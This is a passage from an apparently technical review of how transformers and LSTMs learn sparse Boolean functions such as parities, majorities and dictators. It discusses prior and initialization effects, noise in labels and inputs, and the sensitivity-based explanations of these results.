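The difference in method is smaller than it looks. Vasudeva and colleagues normalize each embedding so that its entries have a standard deviation of 1, then add noise with a standard deviation of almost 4 (a variance of 15). Noise of that size practically replaces the token, much as a random word would. They also obtained the same ordering on validation data and with weaker noise. The studies differ in their tasks. MRPC and QQP require comparing two sentences, whereas the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words that both architectures can find. A task with such a simple solution may leave little room for the architectures to differ, but this explanation is untested. Until someone runs both measures on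 both kinds of task, the claim that trained transformers have lower sensitivity on text holds for some datasets and fails on others.

### Changing the starting weights

If the prior determines what training finds, deliberately changing the prior should change how the trained network extrapolates. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Transformers Logical*, using Boolean tasks with part of the input space missing from the training data.

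The parity of two bits shows the difficulty. If the bits are written as −1 and +1, the target is the product x₁x₂. Suppose the input (−1, −1) is left out of the training data. Then x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals the product on the three remaining inputs but gives −3 instead of +1 on the missing one. The sum has degree 1 and the product has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues found in earlier work that transformers tend towards the lowest-degree solution that fits the training data.

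Ma and colleagues tried two ways to make attention start on the bits that matter for each task. In the first, they set the initial query and key weights to produce this pattern, using two different methods. In the second, they added a learnable matrix, called a mask, to the attention scores and initialized it with the same pattern. The table shows accuracy on the inputs left out of training, averaged over five runs.

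| Task | Standard start | Query-key start, two methods | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |
| Cyclic function of three bits | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |

Every method reached at least 93% accuracy on the training inputs, so the networks fitted the data and differed in what they did on other inputs. Ma and colleagues report that training quickly erased the pattern in the query and key weights, but the pattern in the mask persisted. The 59% for the cyclic function had a standard deviation of 41 points, so this method worked only some of the time.

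This result suggests that the posterior argument depends on which distribution of weights is taken as the prior. Drawing weights narrowly around the chosen query-key pattern and keeping the draws that fit would give networks that still have the pattern, whereas gradient training started with the pattern and moved away from it. Sampling and training are therefore unlikely to agree for every way of choosing the starting weights, and the successful tests all used standard random ones. The mask also changes more than the starting weights, since it adds parameters that training can adjust directly, and the researchers designed each pattern knowing the task.

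### Excluded functions and functions that training misses

A trained network may fail to compute a target for several reasons, and the prior bears on them differently.

| Situation | Example | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| No weights compute the target | A dictator in a globally pooled convolutional network | Training errors remain, however long training lasts |
| Some weights compute it, but they have probability zero | FIRST at every length, in a transformer without a stabilizing constant | Success is possible at tested lengths, failure at some longer one |
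| The weights have positive probability, but training does not reach them | PARITY on 40 bits in transformers | Training errors remain, though other weights would remove them |
| Training fits the data with a different function | Parity of two bits with one input missing | No training errors, but wrong answers on new inputs |

If a function has probability zero at random initialization, it still has probability zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps, provided the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. Under these conditions, each step is a smooth one-to-one map of weight space, and such a map cannot take a set of positive probability into a set of probability zero. ReLU units have corners that complicate the proof, but the conclusion should still hold.

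The estimates of Valle Pérez and colleagues imply that a random fully connected network labels 10,000 MNIST images correctly with a probability of about 10^-800, yet trained networks routinely do so. A low P(f) therefore does not by itself prevent training from finding f. In the posterior argument, a low P(f) counts against f only relative to other functions that fit the same data.

This is why the comparison by Mingard and colleagues cannot explain the third row of the table. They discarded runs that did not fit the training set, so their results describe which function training finds when it succeeds. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers struggled even to fit PARITY on 40 bits, which LSTMs learned easily. Random transformers also almost never compute PARITY, and both may happen because attention dilutes single bits. But with thousands of labelled strings and almost no competing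 simple function that fits them, the posterior would heavily favour PARITY if it had any reasonable prior probability. The transformers therefore fail to fit because the search fails, and the prior is at most indirect evidence about why it does.

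## Learning sparse functions from data

Sparse functions of long strings have low sensitivity. If transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, they should learn such functions more easily than LSTMs do. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this prediction on strings of up to 700 bits, and it mostly held. But several of their results, and two studies from 2026, suggest that low sensitivity is not the main reason transformers learn these functions more easily.

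### Parity over 4 bits and over 40

In the main experiment, the label of a 40-bit string was the parity of the bits at 4 fixed positions. The researchers trained on 30,000 random strings, tested on 10,000 others, and reported the best accuracy over five datasets after extensive tuning. Transformers generalized well. LSTMs only memorized the training strings, reaching 100% accuracy on them but staying near 50% on new ones. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the function easily, but transformers struggled to fit even the training strings.

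Suppose each label is the parity of 4 unknown positions in a random 40-bit string. There are 91,390 ways to choose the positions, so about 20 labelled strings usually contain enough information to identify them. The search is hard because the fourth bit flips the answer half of the time, so a learner that has found the other three positions still predicts no better than chance. Known hardness results show that gradient-based methods need at least n^(ck) steps, where n is the string length, k is the number of relevant positions and c is a constant.

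Transformers learned the 4-bit parity from as few as 2,500 strings in fewer than 10,000 steps. Their accuracy typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped to near 100%. LSTMs showed the same jump on full parity. Both architectures needed the Adam optimizer and failed to learn either kind of parity with plain SGD.

Neither stronger regularization nor added position vectors helped the LSTMs. Stronger regularization, which discourages large weights or randomly switches off units, delayed memorization without preventing it, and still stronger regularization stopped the networks from fitting the data at all. The gap between the architectures depends on string length, however, since both learned both kinds of parity on strings of up to 20 bits.

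A further test combined both functions in one dataset of 15,000 30-bit strings. Each string was labeled with its full parity if its first bit was 1, and with the parity of 4 chosen bits if its first bit was 0.

| | Training accuracy | New strings, full parity | New strings, 4-bit parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | about 75% | 50% | near 100% |
| LSTMs | 100% | near 100% | 50% |

The transformers scored 75%, which is what a network gets if it is right on half of the data and guesses on the other half. The LSTMs memorized the half on which they could not generalize. Since both architectures were trained on the same strings and had the same depth and width, this is the clearest evidence that they differ in which functions they can find.

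### Majorities, dictators and random functions with wrong labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues then flipped a share of the training labels at random and tested the networks on correctly labelled strings. Unlike a network that memorizes, one that has learned the rule will not reproduce the wrong labels.

| Target | Bits | Wrong labels | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | 5–20% | Perfect | Chance |
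| Majority of 5 bits | 50–200 | 10–30% | Near perfect | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
| Dictator | 100–700 | 10–30% | Near perfect | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
| Random function of 5 bits | 50 | 10% | Perfect on all 10 datasets | Below 75% |

On the 4-bit parity, the transformers' training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels. With 10% of labels flipped, they scored 90% on the training set and 100% on new strings. In some runs, they began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and learned functions with much higher sensitivity than the target.

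Transformers can handle longer inputs when the relevant bits are easier to find. In a dictator function, the one relevant bit always equals the label. In a majority of five bits, each relevant bit agrees with the label on 69% of strings, so a learner can find the five bits one at a time. In a parity, each bit agrees with the label exactly half of the time. Transformers learned dictators on 700 bits and majorities on 200, but Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to generalize on parities of 5 bits out of 100. That task has about 75 million possible choices of positions, over 800 times as many as a parity of 4 bits out of 40.

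### Why low sensitivity is a weak explanation

Bhattamishra and colleagues write that the bias towards low sensitivity "is not a direct explanation" for success on sparse parities. As with random labels, a function that only memorizes the training strings labelled 1 fits the data, and its normalized sensitivity is below 3 × 10^-8, compared with 0.1 for the 4-bit parity. A learner that chose the least sensitive function consistent with the data would choose something close to the memorizing function, and would be right on only half of new strings.

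Program length separates the two functions better. Specifying the parity means naming 4 positions out of 40, which takes 17 bits, while storing 30,000 arbitrary labels takes 30,000 bits. A bias towards short descriptions would therefore strongly favour the parity, though the experiments do not show that this bias guides the transformers.

The same comparison makes it harder to attribute the LSTMs' failure to their prior. The finite-state machine that computes the 4-bit parity has about 80 states and takes roughly 1,000 bits to specify. If random LSTMs resembled randomly wired machines, nearly all of those that fitted 30,000 labels would compute the parity. Trained LSTMs memorize the labels instead, which suggests that gradient descent reaches a memorizing solution before it finds the rule.

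Transformers can also memorize the training data before they learn the sparse function. With 1,000 training strings, they overfitted in every run, even though about 20 labels are enough to identify the positions. With 5,000 to 10,000 strings, some of the deeper transformers still overfitted. Their success on sparse parities therefore depends both on the architecture and on having enough data to make memorizing slow.

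The experiments on variable-length strings are a more direct problem for the sensitivity account. The researchers inserted a third symbol, 2, at random places between the bits. The 2s did not affect the label, so 1202201 had the same label as 1001. The functions were parities and majorities of 5 relevant bits, and they still had low sensitivity in an informal sense, because most symbols did not affect the label.

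On these tasks, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally. Both generalized when sequences were shorter than about 40 symbols for parities and 100 for majorities, but neither did on longer ones. Transformers were better only when the lengths varied very little. Transformers generalized only when each position could attend to earlier positions but not to later ones.

A likely reason is that the relevant bits no longer have fixed positions. On fixed-length strings, a transformer can learn to attend to positions 3, 11, 20 and 36. Once the 2s shift the bits, it must first count the 0s and 1s before each position. The transformers' advantage on fixed-length strings may therefore come from how easily attention selects a position, rather than from low sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues list the result as evidence against their hypothesis.

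### Corrupted inputs

In the 2022 experiments, the strings were correct and some labels were wrong. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied the opposite case. They computed the label from a clean string, flipped each bit with probability p, and gave the network the corrupted string with the original label. They then tested whether the network labeled clean strings correctly.

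If fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random, the target function is still the best predictor of the labels, but it may not be if the inputs are corrupted. Suppose the target is the AND of three uniformly random bits and each bit flips with probability 0.25. If the corrupted input is 111, the clean input was 111 with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is 0. The best predictor on corrupted inputs is then the constant 0, which is wrong 12.5% of the time, while AND is wrong 14.5% of the time. A network that learns to predict the training labels as well as possible will therefore learn the constant 0 instead of AND.

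Majorities over an odd number of bits and parities are exceptions, because the target remains the best predictor at any flip rate below 50%. Peters and colleagues first tested majorities of 5 bits out of 20, 5 out of 40 and 3 out of 50, with 2,000 training strings and 300 runs per architecture. Without noise, transformers and LSTMs both learned all three. At modest flip rates, the median transformer beat the best of the 300 LSTMs and came close to the best possible accuracy.

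They also tested a parity of 4 bits out of 20, with 5,000 training strings. Corrupting the input of a parity has the same effect as corrupting its label, because every flip of a relevant bit changes the answer. Flipping each bit with 10% probability makes the label of a 4-bit parity wrong 29.5% of the time. Many runs of both architectures failed, but the transformers succeeded more often, and the LSTMs almost never succeeded with any noise. These findings agree with the 2022 results.

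Peters and colleagues proved that, for a random function of many bits, the best predictor on corrupted strings is on average less sensitive than the function itself. The predictor's normalized sensitivity falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.34 at 20% and 0.24 at 30%. Among several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits, they found none whose best predictor was more sensitive than the function, but they constructed one on six bits.

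Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5, 6 or 7 relevant bits out of 10, with flip rates of up to 30%. The transformers predicted the labels of corrupted strings almost as well as possible and overfitted little. On clean strings they succeeded only where the target and the best predictor for corrupted strings had nearly the same sensitivity and error. The gap between these two functions explains the failure without any simplicity bias, because a learner that minimizes its error on corrupted data will favor the best predictor over the target. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They also ran no LSTMs on these functions, so the experiment cannot show that transformers do worse than LSTMs.

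To isolate the bias, they built a "trap" in which the data hardly distinguish the target from the best predictor. The target depends on 8 of 14 bits and is 1 when exactly three or four of those 8 are ones. Each input bit is flipped with probability 20%. These definitions imply that the best predictor is also 1 when there are two ones. It is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the target on corrupted strings, but its average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the target. It matches the target on 89% of clean strings.

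Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also missed the target, in their case because they memorized the training data. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards sensitive functions let the transformers learn the target, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula rewards high sensitivity.

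It also failed on a majority of 4 bits out of 30, with ties counted as 1 and a flip rate of 32%. The best predictor is OR, which fits the corrupted data much better than the target does and has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with the target's 1.5. The transformers' lead over LSTMs nearly disappeared on this task.

The trap experiment is good evidence that the bias can determine which of two equally well-fitting functions a network learns, though it used only one function and 19 runs per architecture. The broader claim that the bias makes transformers especially unsuitable for corrupted inputs has less support, because LSTMs did no better in any reported comparison.

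### Transformers and fully connected networks

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities over half of the input bits. These parities are not sparse, and their normalized sensitivity is 1/2, the same as the average random function's. Paren trained three-block transformers and three-layer ReLU networks with Adam-type optimizers for 10,000 steps and averaged the results of at least five runs.

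With 8,000 training strings, both architectures reliably learned parities of 8 bits out of 16, generalizing from about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Transformers can therefore learn functions of quite high sensitivity on short strings. With ten times as much data, the fully connected networks reached 11 bits out of 22, but the transformers got worse. When every training string was new, they could not learn parities on 12 or more bits within 10,000 steps.

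The table shows the transformers' accuracy on a parity of 9 bits out of 18. In the last two columns, the number of steps grows with the dataset, so that the network sees each string about 320 times.

| Training strings | Train, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Train, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
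| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer memorized the training strings when there were few of them, and when there were many it had not fitted anything after 10,000 steps. Training for longer fixed this for 80,000 strings, so the extra data slowed learning but did not prevent it. The two training schedules are identical at 8,000 strings, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% gives an idea of how much the results vary between sets of runs.

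Paren also made the parities unreliable, so that they matched the label on only 60% to 90% of examples. The procedure flips one relevant bit in each unreliable example, which for a parity is the same as giving the wrong label. As the reliability fell, the fully connected networks often memorized the training data and lost more accuracy than the transformers. The transformers lost more as the number of bits grew. Larger datasets widened both differences. Paren notes that the transformers' robustness to noise agrees with the findings of Peters and colleagues. It also fits the 2022 results on wrong labels.

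In a harder dataset, one parity of up to 14 bits always matched the label, and five parities of 2 to 6 bits each matched it 60% of the time. With 8,000 training strings, both the fully connected networks and the transformers usually failed to use the reliable parity when it had 10 or more bits. When every training string was new, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

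The transformers in these comparisons differed from the other models in more than attention. They had about 35 times as many parameters, and only they were trained with weight decay and dropout, regularization methods that also discourage memorizing. This difference in training could partly explain their robustness to noise. Paren describes the comparison as an illustration of how the models differ, not as a head-to-head evaluation.

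### Sparse parities on long strings

The theorem of Kövér and colleagues seems to conflict with these successes, because it implies that almost no random transformer computes a sparse parity once the input is long enough.

But 40 bits is too short for the theorem to apply. One of the networks that learned the 4-bit parity in 2022 had two layers and a width of 128. For that network, the bound cannot hold below about 206 bits, and the real threshold is probably much higher.

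The mechanism behind the theorem is also weak at this length. To compute the 4-bit parity, the network's extra symbol can attend to the four relevant positions and ignore the other 37. If the relevant positions have a score of 5.2 and the others a score of 0, the four together receive 95% of the attention. Each relevant bit then contributes about 24% of the average, and the fully connected part of the network only has to distinguish five possible counts of ones. On 1,000 bits, the score needed for the same 95% rises only to 8.5. In full parity, every bit matters, so each receives about 2.4% of the attention when it is spread evenly, and the network must distinguish 41 counts.

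Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on sparse parities, and the resulting sensitivity profiles resembled those of networks that had failed to learn full parity. This fits the 2022 failure on 100 bits, but neither failure confirms the theorem, because it also excludes dictators, which transformers learned on 700 bits with wrong labels. The relevant bits are easier to find for a dictator, whose single bit matches the label by itself, than for a sparse parity, which shows no signal until the network has found all of its bits.
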